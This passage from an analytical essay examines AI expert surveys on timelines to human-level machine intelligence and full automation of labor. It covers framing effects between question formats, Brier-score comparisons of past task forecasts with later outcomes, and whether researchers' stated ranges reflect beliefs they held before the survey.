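The gap is clear in these raw answers, so the fitted curves did not create it. Respondents gave HLMI an average 34.7% chance of arriving within 20 years, and FAOL 12.3%. With roughly 390 people in the smaller group, the standard error of that difference is at most about 3 percentage points.

The median dates for FAOL are 35, 50 and 50 years later than those for HLMI, which looks more like a delay of about half a century than the doubling that separates the two formats. The 2016 medians, which Grace lists for every combination of format and wording, are similar. Among people who filled in years, the median answers were 15, 40 and 100 years for HLMI and 50, 90 and 200 for FAOL, so the even-chance dates were again 50 years apart. (The appendix to the 2016 article by Grace and colleagues gives 100 years for the middle FAOL figure.) Among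 people who filled in probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. Grace points out that this is a factor of a thousand, which had fallen to a factor of 15 by 2023.

The two formats give nearly the same date for the median respondent's 10% chance of FAOL, and exactly the same date for people who expect FAOL early. The respondent at the 15th percentile of dates put a 10% chance 10 years away, and the respondent at the 85th percentile of probabilities gave FAOL a 10% chance within 10 years. The formats differ much only at higher probabilities.

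The medians also don't show the split between near-zero and near-certain forecasts for 2080 and 2100. In Adamczewski's fitted curves, most people's probabilities are still very low in 2040 and 2060, while a minority's are far higher. By 2500 most curves are close to certainty, but a substantial minority are not. Some of the FAOL group seem to have answered much as the HLMI group did, since at least 15% of those who gave years put the 50% date no more than 20 years away, which is the HLMI median. The split in 2080 and 2100 is less certain than it looks, because the curves for people in the fixed-years format are extrapolated beyond 2073.

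### Disruption, adoption and physical work

Because only the HLMI question ruled out a major disruption to science, the FAOL group was free to allow for a world war. For this to explain the gap, researchers would have to think a catastrophe very likely. If HLMI implies FAOL, then:

chance of FAOL by 2043 ≥ chance of no disruption × chance of HLMI by 2043 without disruption

The median answers of 2% and 30% imply that the chance of avoiding a disruption is at most 7%. The average answers imply a lower risk, but still about a two-in-three chance that something will disrupt science within twenty years. Few researchers can believe disruption is that likely. Most probably never thought about it when answering the FAOL question, because nobody who saw only that question could notice that a clause was missing.

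A preprint of the 2023 article added two more suggestions, based on the team's experience of testing the questions. One is that people take FAOL to require adoption. "Full automation of labor" does sound more like a description of an economy than "high-level machine intelligence" does. But both definitions include an instruction to ignore adoption, and the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts 2022) repeats it just before the FAOL question.

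People can still miss that the survey asked about capability, regardless of deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* wrongly describes the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models drafted most of that review, so the error may not have been a person's, but the human researchers who checked the text did not correct it.

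If adoption accounted for the whole gap, respondents would be expecting employers to keep paying people for half a century to do work that machines could do better for less. Law and habit might keep people in some jobs for that long, but hardly in most. Respondents also don't seem to have allowed for slow adoption when they considered single jobs, since most gave retail sales at least an even chance of being automatable by 2043. The misreading would have to start at the phrase "full automation of labor". The published answers don't rule that out.

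The preprint also suggests that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" and of mental work when they read "task". A forecaster who pictures plumbers and roofers would expect automation to wait for robotics, which may take much longer than software. But the forecasts for single milestones don't follow this pattern. AI researcher is a desk job, and the 2023 aggregate forecast for automating it was later than for any of the 39 tasks in the survey, including installing the wiring in a house. Physical work may add some years to the FAOL forecast, but it can't explain why the forecast for this desk job was also later than the one for HLMI, which covers "every task".

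### Thinking about the last job

The FAOL group had already estimated when four jobs would be automated, and when one more that each person expected to be among the last would be. In 2016, by contrast, AI Impacts asked the HLMI question on its own.

The question about the last job matters because full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives only when the job that is hardest to automate has been automated. People asked about "every task" may picture a fairly typical hard task and give a date for that, a mistake they are unlikely to make if they have just named the job they think is hardest to automate.

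The difference can amount to decades. Suppose the curve for Carla, the invented respondent with the median HLMI answers, describes a single hard job, with a 50% chance of automation within 20 years. Suppose also that there are ten such jobs and that each is automated independently of the others. The chance of automating all ten within 20 years is then 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and the chance of automating all ten reaches 50% only after about 58 years. Real jobs are far from independent, since one advance in AI would help automate many of them, so the true delay would be shorter. Still, the calculation shows how a person could consistently give 20 years for one hard job and something near the FAOL median of 70 for all of them.

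Grace favoured this kind of explanation in 2017, writing that asking about specific jobs "massively changes HLMI forecasts". But the FAOL group also read a different definition, so the survey can't show that the jobs were responsible. Not every job on the list would push the answer later, either. Respondents expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to be automatable fairly soon, so anyone who treated those two jobs as typical would have given an earlier date for FAOL.

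Some of this could be checked without a new survey, because the anonymised answers are public. Each person in the FAOL group forecast dates for both their chosen last job and FAOL itself. If the two dates are usually almost the same, people probably did reason from the hardest job. A future round could test whether the prompt caused the gap by dropping the job questions for half of the FAOL group and asking half of the HLMI group to name the hardest task they can think of before giving a date.

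### What counts as a task

In everyday English, a task is something fairly small with a clear end, such as translating a page or folding a shirt. A job also includes responsibilities that nobody has written down. A shop manager, for example, has to notice that two employees have stopped speaking to each other and work out what to do about it. The survey team meant "task" to include such responsibilities, but the HLMI definition doesn't make that explicit. A respondent who pictured a long list of well-specified assignments would be forecasting something easier than HLMI.

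The forecast dates for single milestones fit this explanation better than the other explanations. The dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the date for HLMI, although each job would count as a task if "task" were as broad as the team intended. Grace warned in 2017 against comparing the survey's tasks with similar-sounding jobs, because a "math researcher" does much more than the narrow task labeled "math research" in the survey's chart.

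Respondents also gave a later date for one narrow task than for HLMI. VentureBeat reported that they put an even chance of AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics 27 years away, compared with 24 years for HLMI. This suggests that people who gave a date for "every task" had not tried to think of the hardest ones. Respondents didn't necessarily contradict themselves, since few answered both questions. A respondent might also have thought such problems beyond human mathematicians, in which case HLMI wouldn't require solving them.

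A narrow reading of "task" probably explains why the forecasts for difficult single jobs come after HLMI. The question about the last job is a more likely explanation for why FAOL comes later than all four of the listed jobs. Both could easily be affecting the forecasts, with the narrow reading making the HLMI date too early and the last-job question making the FAOL date later.

### A difference of meaning or a framing effect

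Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They would call it a framing effect "insofar as HLMI and FAOL refer to the same event", and the possible explanations differ on whether they do. If one group imagined software and the other imagined plumbers, they were forecasting different events, and both dates could be right. The same is true if the gap comes from adoption, a narrow reading of "task" or the disruption clause, which makes the HLMI question about a world that avoids disruption. If the gap instead comes from asking about jobs first, both groups would have had the same event in mind, and one would have thought harder about what could delay it.

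People outside the survey disagree about this too. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites the 69-year gap as an example of how changing one word can affect forecasts. Connacher Murphy, an author of the panel's report, replied that people can reasonably dispute whether automating all tasks and automating all occupations are the same thing. Murphy's view is more convincing, because more than one word changed and most of the plausible explanations involve respondents picturing different things when they read the two questions.

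If respondents took "task" narrowly, 2047 is a good record of when they expected AI to be able to do a long list of well-defined assignments, but it is too early for HLMI as AI Impacts defined it.

### Which date to publish

Adamczewski would combine the two questions into one forecast, which gives an even chance in 2073. He argues that readers will remember only one number, so publishing two lets people choose the one that suits them. To see which they choose, he looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

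Seven articles are a small sample, but the press and the organisers have favoured HLMI as well. VentureBeat's headline was about AI beating humans at all tasks, and the much later date for occupations appeared only in the body of the article. When AI Impacts first announced its 2022 results, it summarised them with only the HLMI date and admitted that leaving out FAOL was biased.

Grace and colleagues keep the two questions separate and give both dates in their abstract. The 2023 summary on the AI Impacts blog uses a single range for both, reporting that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by one to five decades, and notes that the two questions "got very different answers".

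Adamczewski's best argument for averaging the task and occupation forecasts is consistency, since the survey's results already average two question formats that give different answers. But both formats ask about the same event, so any difference between their answers must be an error, and averaging is sensible when nobody knows which answer is closer to the truth. Respondents may see automating all tasks and automating all occupations as different events, in which case an average of the two would not be a forecast of either.

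The pooled date also depends on how the questions are weighted, and Adamczewski weighted them equally. About 69% of the answers were about HLMI, so weighting every answer equally would have given an earlier date, and neither choice is obviously better. He has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement. His complaint about selective quotation is fair, but reporting both dates, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, would address it without a pooled date.

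### Odds of extinction and votes about 2030

How a question is asked can have a much larger effect when the probabilities are small. In a study that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction. Bouchard reports that their median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning.

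As with tasks and occupations, two things changed together. People answered in a "1 in X" format, which makes tiny chances easy to write down, instead of a percentage box, which tends to produce whole numbers. They also saw examples of what a very rare event looks like. Murphy regards this as a problem of measuring low probabilities, separate from question wording in general. That distinction is reasonable, and there is no reason to expect an even-chance date for HLMI to move by a factor of 750,000.

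It matters more for ESPAI's own questions about extinction, where the median answers were 5% or 10%. Grace and colleagues accept that examples of rare events might lower their respondents' answers too, though they think training in AI and mathematics may offer some protection. They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, the opposite of what one would expect if unfamiliarity with small probabilities were inflating the estimates.

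The LEAP survey had a different problem, a mismatch between the question and the published wording of the result. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each one as the best match for actual progress. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

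A predicted share of votes is not a probability. One panelist might see a 23% chance that progress will be rapid enough for everyone to pick that description, and a 77% chance that nobody will pick it. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Both would answer 23%, although the second gives rapid progress no chance. Bouchard makes the same point with elections, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean a 55% chance of winning.

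Murphy defended the design because asking about the panel's later verdict gives a question about vague scenarios a definite answer, which the institute can use to reward good forecasts. But the institute changed the report, which by December 2, 2025 stated that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard gives much of the credit for the change to titotal, a pseudonymous writer who had pressed the same objection.

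The panel's 2026 question about AGI also depends on what panelists will say later, but the Forecasting Research Institute avoided this mistake by asking for the probability of a majority verdict. The answer is therefore a probability, though of the panel's verdict and not of AGI itself.

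## How the forecasts fared on milestones AI has since reached

Nobody can yet score the even-chance dates for HLMI or FAOL, because those dates are still decades away. But AI researchers also gave dates for narrower tasks, and AI has since done some of those tasks. The median forecasts from 2016 were about right over their first six and a half years. The 2023 and 2024 forecasts for solving a famous open mathematics problem gave even-chance dates more than twenty years after AI solved one.

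### How to score a range of dates

One of the 2016 tasks was to transcribe speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person can. The median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%. If one person had given all three answers and machines first managed the task after six years, that person would have put the chance of it happening by then at between 10% and 50%.

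The simplest test is whether the outcome fell inside the 10–90% range. Six years is between 5 and 20, so this forecast is a hit, though one hit means little. Over many milestones, a well-calibrated person's ranges would contain the outcome about 80% of the time. About 10% of the milestones would arrive before the range, and about 10% after it or not at all.

Counting hits doesn't show where in the range each outcome fell, but an analyst can find this by reading the cumulative curve at the date of the outcome. Drawing a straight line between this person's first two answers puts the curve at 18% after six years. A well-calibrated person's readings would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Readings that cluster near 0% mean milestones are arriving sooner than the person expected. If they cluster at both ends, the ranges are too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the ranges are too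 wide.

Milestones that haven't arrived also count, because dropping them would leave mostly early arrivals and bias the results. If machines still couldn't transcribe the speech after 12 years, the curve would already be at 58%, so the final reading would be higher.

Another way to include them is to pick a date and treat the forecast as a yes-or-no prediction. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The person above gave an 18% chance of success within six years, and AI succeeded in that time, so the score is (1 − 0.18)², or about 0.67. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time always gets 0.25. Unlike a hit rate, the Brier score doesn't reward very wide ranges such as "between 1 and 1,000 years".

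### The 2016 forecasts after six and a half years

Levermore (2023), in a blog post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compared the 2016 forecasts for 32 tasks with what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023. Levermore used the median answers from the fixed-probabilities format. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of choosing to, so Levermore treated anything done by February 2023 as having been feasible a year earlier, 5.5 years after the survey.

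By this count, AI had done ten of the tasks, while the median answers implied about nine. The table lists those ten and the mathematics milestone, with times in years from the survey.

| Milestone | Survey | 10% | 50% | 90% | Reached after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group images of unseen objects into classes | 2016 | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | under 6.5 |
| Turn a short video into a 3D model and show the scene from a new angle | 2016 | 5 | 10 | 20 | under 6.5 |
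| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2016 | 5 | 10 | 20 | under 6.5 |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than those in training | 2016 | 3 | 5 | 10 | under 6.5 |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2016 | 3 | 10 | 20 | under 6.5 |
| Answer "easily Googleable" factoid questions better than an expert | 2016 | 3 | 5 | 10 | under 6.5 |
| Answer "easily Googleable" open-ended questions better than an expert | 2016 | 5 | 10 | 15 | under 6.5 |
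| Give good answers to factual questions that have no definite answer | 2016 | 4 | 10 | 17.5 | under 6.5 |
| Explain a machine's moves in any computer game to a layman | 2016 | 5 | 10 | 15 | under 6.5 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | under 6.5 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | — | 27 | — | 2.9 |
| The same | 2024 | — | about 29 | — | 1.8 |

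In 2016, researchers gave six of the ten tasks an even chance of being achieved within ten years, and AI achieved all six early. They gave the other four an even chance within five years or less. Those four were checked only once, in 2023, so it's unclear whether AI achieved them before or after the forecast dates.

Four more tasks were late: beating the best StarCraft players, winning at new Angry Birds levels, beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and folding laundry. Their even-chance dates were all 4 to 5.5 years away when researchers made the forecasts, and Levermore judged that AI had done none of them. The even-chance dates for the other 18 tasks had not yet come. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

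Some of these verdicts are debatable. Counting the task of explaining game moves as done seems generous, since it covers any game that machines play well. Levermore gives a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks AI had managed.

The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore found that they would have scored worse if every date had been 1.5 times as far away (about 0.26) or two-thirds as far away (0.29). But someone who gave every task a 28% chance, which also implies nine tasks achieved, would have scored 0.22. The researchers were therefore good at predicting how many tasks AI would manage, but much worse at predicting which ones.

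The researchers had some idea of which tasks AI would manage sooner. AI had managed four of the eight tasks they gave at least an even chance, and six of the other 24. When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. That was a single unlucky shuffle, but the average over all possible shuffles, 0.27, is still clearly worse than 0.21.

Levermore worried that it was unfair to the researchers to round each forecast down to the nearest stated probability, so that a chance between 10% and 50% counted as 10%. Drawing straight lines between the median answers instead makes little difference, giving a score of 0.22.

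### Why most task forecasts later moved back

Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 of the tasks and found that, between the 2016 survey and those of 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates moved later for 15 and earlier for three. This suggests that respondents were disappointed with progress, which is hard to reconcile with Levermore's finding that AI was roughly on schedule.

Part of the shift is automatic, because respondents count years from the day they answer and can't give a negative number. In 2022, they couldn't give a date earlier than 2022 for a task that researchers had once expected by 2021, even if they thought AI could already do it. Grace and colleagues asked about all the old tasks again, whether or not they thought AI had already managed them.

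This problem affects the change between the two later surveys less. The forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for the other 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. The surveys were about 14 months apart, so the average wait shrank by a little over two years.

### The unsolved mathematics problem

The mathematics milestone, new in 2023, requires an AI system to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems "without more input from humans". The survey's example was the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In the 2023 forecast, this had an even chance of happening by 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks. The median in the 2024 survey was about 2054.

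OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. They proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach infinite speed at some point within a finite time. According to 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked the whole proof in 17 hours using Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In late November, RuNews24's *Решают задачи тысячелетия за считаные месяцы* (2026) reported the announcement of an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

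September 2026 is, if anything, too late a date for the milestone, because the definition of "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the work. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents on Navier–Stokes, though not as subject experts, and a strict judge might count this as human input. That would hardly affect the date, because the milestone doesn't require a Millennium problem, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

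Only the dates at which the forecasts reach 50% are available, so scoring the forecasts requires estimating the earlier probabilities. An exponential curve is a reasonable guess, since it roughly matches the HLMI forecast, which reaches 10% after 4 years and 50% after 24. An exponential curve that reaches 50% after 27 years gives about 7% by September 2026, and the equivalent curve for the 2024 forecast gives about 4%. In both cases, the outcome probably came before the aggregate 10–90% range began.

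Todd, who had expected faster progress than most forecasters, gave a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Older forecasts for mathematics also look too late. In 2016, the median respondent thought AI would not have a 10% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for young mathematicians, until 2031. Systems that can settle Millennium problems can presumably match them already.

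### Individual answers and the two formats

These scores are for medians and averages, so they don't show how many people gave the actual date a real chance. For the mathematics milestone, an analyst could work this out from the anonymised 2023 answers. About 250 people gave dates for each task, roughly half of them in each format. In the fixed-probabilities half, the analyst would count the people who gave the milestone at least a 10% chance of being reached within three years.

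The HLMI answers are a rough guide to how the mathematics answers varied, because the two aggregate forecasts were only three years apart. Respondents' dates for a 10% chance of HLMI were 2 years away at the 15th percentile and 5 years away at the median. If the mathematics answers were similar, between 15% and 50% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of success by autumn 2026, and the rest, at least half the group, gave ranges that began too late to include the outcome.

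An analyst would need many milestones to judge whether people's ranges are too narrow in general. Independent judges would first have to agree on when AI reached each one. The analyst could then look up the probability that each person's curve gives for that date, or for today's date if AI still can't do the task. The flexible curves that Adamczewski used would be safer than gamma curves, since the 10% and 90% answers determine whether an outcome falls inside the range.

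The same data could show which format came closer on the mathematics problem. Without fitting curves, an analyst could compare the share of the fixed-years group who gave at least a 50% chance within ten years with the share of the other group whose 50% year was at most ten years away. But when a milestone comes this early, the format that produces earlier dates will come closer, whether or not it is more accurate in general.

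The 2016 tasks would make a fairer test. The earliest date in their fixed-years questions was ten years after the survey, in the summer of 2026, so whether AI could do each task by then now has a yes-or-no answer. Levermore compared the formats on ten of these tasks and found that the fixed-years format gave later forecasts for five, the same forecast for three and earlier ones for two. For writing a song good enough for the US top 40, the median respondent put a 50% chance at ten years in the fixed-probabilities format, but gave a 27.5% chance within ten years in the fixed-years format. The fixed-years forecast has a Brier score of 0.53 if AI could do this by summer 2026 and 0.08 if it couldn't, while the fixed-probabilities forecast scores 0.25 either way.

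The forecasts for whole jobs are less useful for comparing question formats. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports an even chance that truck driving would be automated within ten years under both formats, so the outcome can't show which format was more accurate.

### Forecasts for the next year or two

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would perform by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Five questions were about benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) chosen for their relevance to AI research.

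| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and only the Cybench forecast was far off. The FrontierMath forecast may have been easier than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 had already raised the score to 24% when some people answered. The same forecasters did worse on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

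LEAP's experts expected slower progress. In a round that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the top score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the level forecast for 2030, soon after the round closed. A reader commented that this meant solving five problems, three of which earlier models had already solved.

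In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts to forecast the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI completes with 80% success, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. It was 1.5 hours when the round opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the round closed.

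Todd forecast on LEAP that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI had reached 94% by September. Todd also checked his intervals on five LEAP questions. Three results were inside the intervals or on course to be, and the other two were far above them. Five questions are too few to show whether his intervals were generally too narrow, but the check at least tests one person's ranges rather than a group's median.

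### From tasks to human-level AI

The mathematics result alone doesn't show that the HLMI forecast is also decades too late, because the tasks that arrive earliest are always the first that anyone can score. Even if the 2023 forecasts for all 39 tasks were perfectly calibrated, about four tasks should arrive before the year by which they were given a 10% chance of arriving, and each of those forecasts would look badly wrong at the time. The mathematics forecast is strong evidence of a general error only if many of the other tasks are early too.

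Even then, the errors would not be independent. A single advance in language models can bring forward coding, mathematics and question answering together. If the errors on n tasks all have a correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information about the average error as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the 32 tasks provide about as much evidence as three independent tasks. The recent LEAP misses overlap heavily with the mathematics result, since they also concern mathematics and code.

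HLMI also depends on abilities that these tests don't measure. In 2023 researchers expected HLMI to arrive about three years before AI solved a famous mathematics problem, but AI has now solved several and HLMI has not arrived. The error in the mathematics forecast therefore can't simply be used to estimate the error in the HLMI forecast.

Accuracy on short-range forecasts also doesn't show whose HLMI date to trust. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. The HLMI forecasts themselves have had only one weak test so far. The 2016 aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and HLMI did not arrive by then, an outcome the forecast had given a 90% chance.

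## Whether the stated ranges express uncertainty that researchers hold

The HLMI dates may not record anything researchers believed before they opened the survey, whether or not the dates turn out to be right. A researcher who answers 5, 20 and 50 years may have thought about the question and be that uncertain. Another may give the same three numbers because the form has three boxes and these seem reasonable. Their answers look identical in the data, so the main evidence for telling them apart is the gap between answers to the different question formats.

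### The argument from instability

The case against a considered view has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Both formats ask about the same thing, a person's cumulative curve for HLMI.
2. A person with a settled curve would give answers that fit it in either format, apart from small random errors.
3. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the two groups had similar beliefs.
4. The two groups' even-chance dates differ by a factor of two.
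5. Many respondents were therefore not reading their answers off a settled curve.

The premises about random assignment and the size of the gap are well supported. *Forecasting Transformative AI* objected that no statistical analysis supported the 2016 difference, but Grace and colleagues found it just significant in a regression (p = .044), and chance can't explain the gap in the much larger 2023 sample.

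Logically, both formats ask about the same thing, but respondents may not read them that way. They might ignore the chance that HLMI never arrives when they give years, but count it when they give probabilities. They could then have a settled answer to each question and still seem inconsistent. This probably explains only part of the inconsistency, because few respondents seem to seriously doubt that HLMI will arrive.

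The weakest premise is that a settled belief would produce matching answers, because people can know something well and still report it with a consistent bias. A commuter who knows a drive well might overestimate its length in miles and underestimate it in minutes. Random errors mostly cancel out across 800 people, but a shared bias does not.

The word "many" in the conclusion also needs care, because the share of people affected depends on how far the format moves each answer. The average probabilities for HLMI within 20 years differ by at least 15 percentage points between formats. Since no one's probability can change by more than 100 points, the format must affect at least 15% of people. If it never moves anyone by more than 30 points, it must affect at least half. The true share could be higher, because any answers that move in the opposite direction offset part of the average difference.

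So up to 85% of respondents could be perfectly consistent. Without answers from the same people in both formats, we can't tell whether a few people are very inconsistent or most are slightly inconsistent. Slight inconsistency in most people seems more likely, because answers differ between the formats both among respondents who expect HLMI early and among those who expect it late.

### Three ways to read the gap

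Researchers may have real beliefs that surveys measure with a bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* seems to assume this when it lists framing effects among the biases of expert surveys, since a bias is a departure from some true value. If so, an analyst who knew the size of the bias could subtract it. The gap between the two question formats should stay about the same from one survey to the next, and a real change of opinion should appear in both.

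Alternatively, researchers may have no curve until someone asks for one, and construct it as they answer. The best-known evidence that people do this comes from gambling experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began publishing in 1971. They offered people two bets of roughly equal value, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but asked a higher price to sell the riskier one, so they can't have relied on a single fixed preference both times. Slovic later argued that people often build a preference while they answer, and that being asked for a price makes them focus more on the size of the prize.

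Political scientists have found something similar in opinion surveys. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when interviewers asked people the same policy questions several times over four years, many switched sides almost at random. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed a milder account in 1992, in which people hold a mixture of considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A forecast constructed during a survey can therefore still be informative, because AI researchers have plenty of relevant knowledge to draw on. But it should change more easily than a forecast they already held when the survey is repeated or the earlier questions are different. The gap between a person's answers should also be larger if they have thought less about the topic.

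A researcher may also have an *imprecise belief*, one that rules out some probabilities without settling on one. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value. Many philosophers now represent an imprecise belief as a set of curves rather than a single curve. James Joyce compares the set to a committee in which each member has an exact opinion, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. A researcher might be confident that the chance of HLMI by 2043 is between 30% and 50% but have no view about where in that range it lies.

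The statistician Peter Walley interpreted this idea in terms of bets. Given a ticket that pays $100 if HLMI arrives by 2043, the researcher would buy it for less than $30 or sell it for more than $50, but would do neither at prices in between. Adam Elga objects that this is irrational, because the researcher could turn down a chance to buy a ticket for $35 and then a chance to sell one for $45, although taking both offers would guarantee a $10 profit. Elga may be right about how people ought to think, but AI researchers could still easily have beliefs of this kind.

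If researchers' beliefs are imprecise, the answers of 30% and 50% for 2043 are both compatible with what they believe, and the question format determines which one they give. But imprecision doesn't explain why asking for years nearly always gives the earlier forecast. Something else, such as a tendency to stay close to the present, must shift the answers in that direction.

| Test | Biased instrument | Constructed answer | Imprecise belief |
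|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again in the same format a month later | Nearly the same answer | Often a different answer | A different answer, within limits |
| Show people what their answer implies in the other format | They correct one of the two | They may go along with whichever they saw last | They find both acceptable |
| Compare people who have thought a lot and a little | Similar gaps | A larger gap among those who have thought little | Similar gaps, unless thinking turns up new evidence |

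### How much respondents had thought about it

Besides the 7.6% of respondents who had given the timing of HLMI "a great deal" of thought, those who had given it "a lot" probably had a view too. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, a companion question about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines included text explaining these options. The example beside "a great deal" was "This has been a particular interest of mine", and the text beside "a lot" was "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic".

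In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that 8% of respondents had thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI and another 31% had thought about it a lot. If respondents understood those options as they did when asked about social impacts, about two in five had a view before the survey. Even a person with a view, such as "probably in my lifetime", may never have turned it into probabilities for particular years.

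The impossible answers are more direct evidence of shallow thinking. Grace and colleagues found falling probabilities in 3.1% of the 2023 timing answers, and 7.5% of the people who answered timing questions gave at least one such answer. In 2022 the figures were 1.8% and 5.3%. Respondents answered between six and seven timing questions on average, and the 206 people who gave falling probabilities in 2023 did so on fewer than three each. Most of these people could evidently use the format some of the time, which suggests haste as much as misunderstanding.

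Careless answers are probably more common than 3.1%, since an answer can be careless without being impossible. The impossible answers did not cause the gap between formats, because the team removed them before calculating it.

If respondents construct their answers, those who have thought more should show a smaller gap. Grace and colleagues compare respondents by how much they had thought only for questions about AI's effects. People who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median 9% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% among people who had thought little. This difference in opinion doesn't show whether either group is more consistent.

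An analyst could use the anonymised data to make the missing comparison. In 2023, 1,113 people said they had given social impacts a lot or a great deal of thought, and 621 said little or very little. If the same proportions hold among those who answered the HLMI question, the difference between the two groups' format gaps would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The analyst could probably tell if more thought cut the 20-point gap in half, but would miss a smaller effect. Any difference might not be due to more thought, since people who think a lot about AI may differ in other ways too.

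A survey that finds no gap between formats doesn't prove that its respondents had settled beliefs. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* found no significant difference between formats, yet the AI researchers it surveyed rated their confidence in their own forecasts at a median of 51%, on a scale where 50% meant "somewhat confident".

### What changed between surveys and what stayed the same

Answers with no content wouldn't change in response to events. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts for HLMI and for narrower milestones moved by very different amounts. Grace and colleagues give the following changes for people who answered with years, where a positive number means a shorter wait.

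| Milestone | Fall in years until a 50% chance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Answer factual questions that have no definite answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Win a 5 km city race as a two-legged robot | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 |
| Do a retail salesperson's job | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Fold laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| Drive a truck | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
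| Assemble any LEGO set | −0.4 | −2.6 to 1.7 |

The surveys were about 1.2 years apart, so a wait shrinks by that much even if the expected date stays the same. The last three rows therefore show no sign of growing optimism. Seven of the 32 narrow tasks moved closer by a statistically significant amount, and none moved significantly further away. Chance alone would produce one or two significant changes. Apart from the robot race, the milestones in the table that moved most involve language or dealing with people, as one would expect after a year of progress in chatbots.

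This is good evidence that respondents were drawing on what they knew about AI, but it doesn't show that they had a settled forecast. Someone making up a date on the spot would also choose an earlier one after a year of news about ChatGPT.

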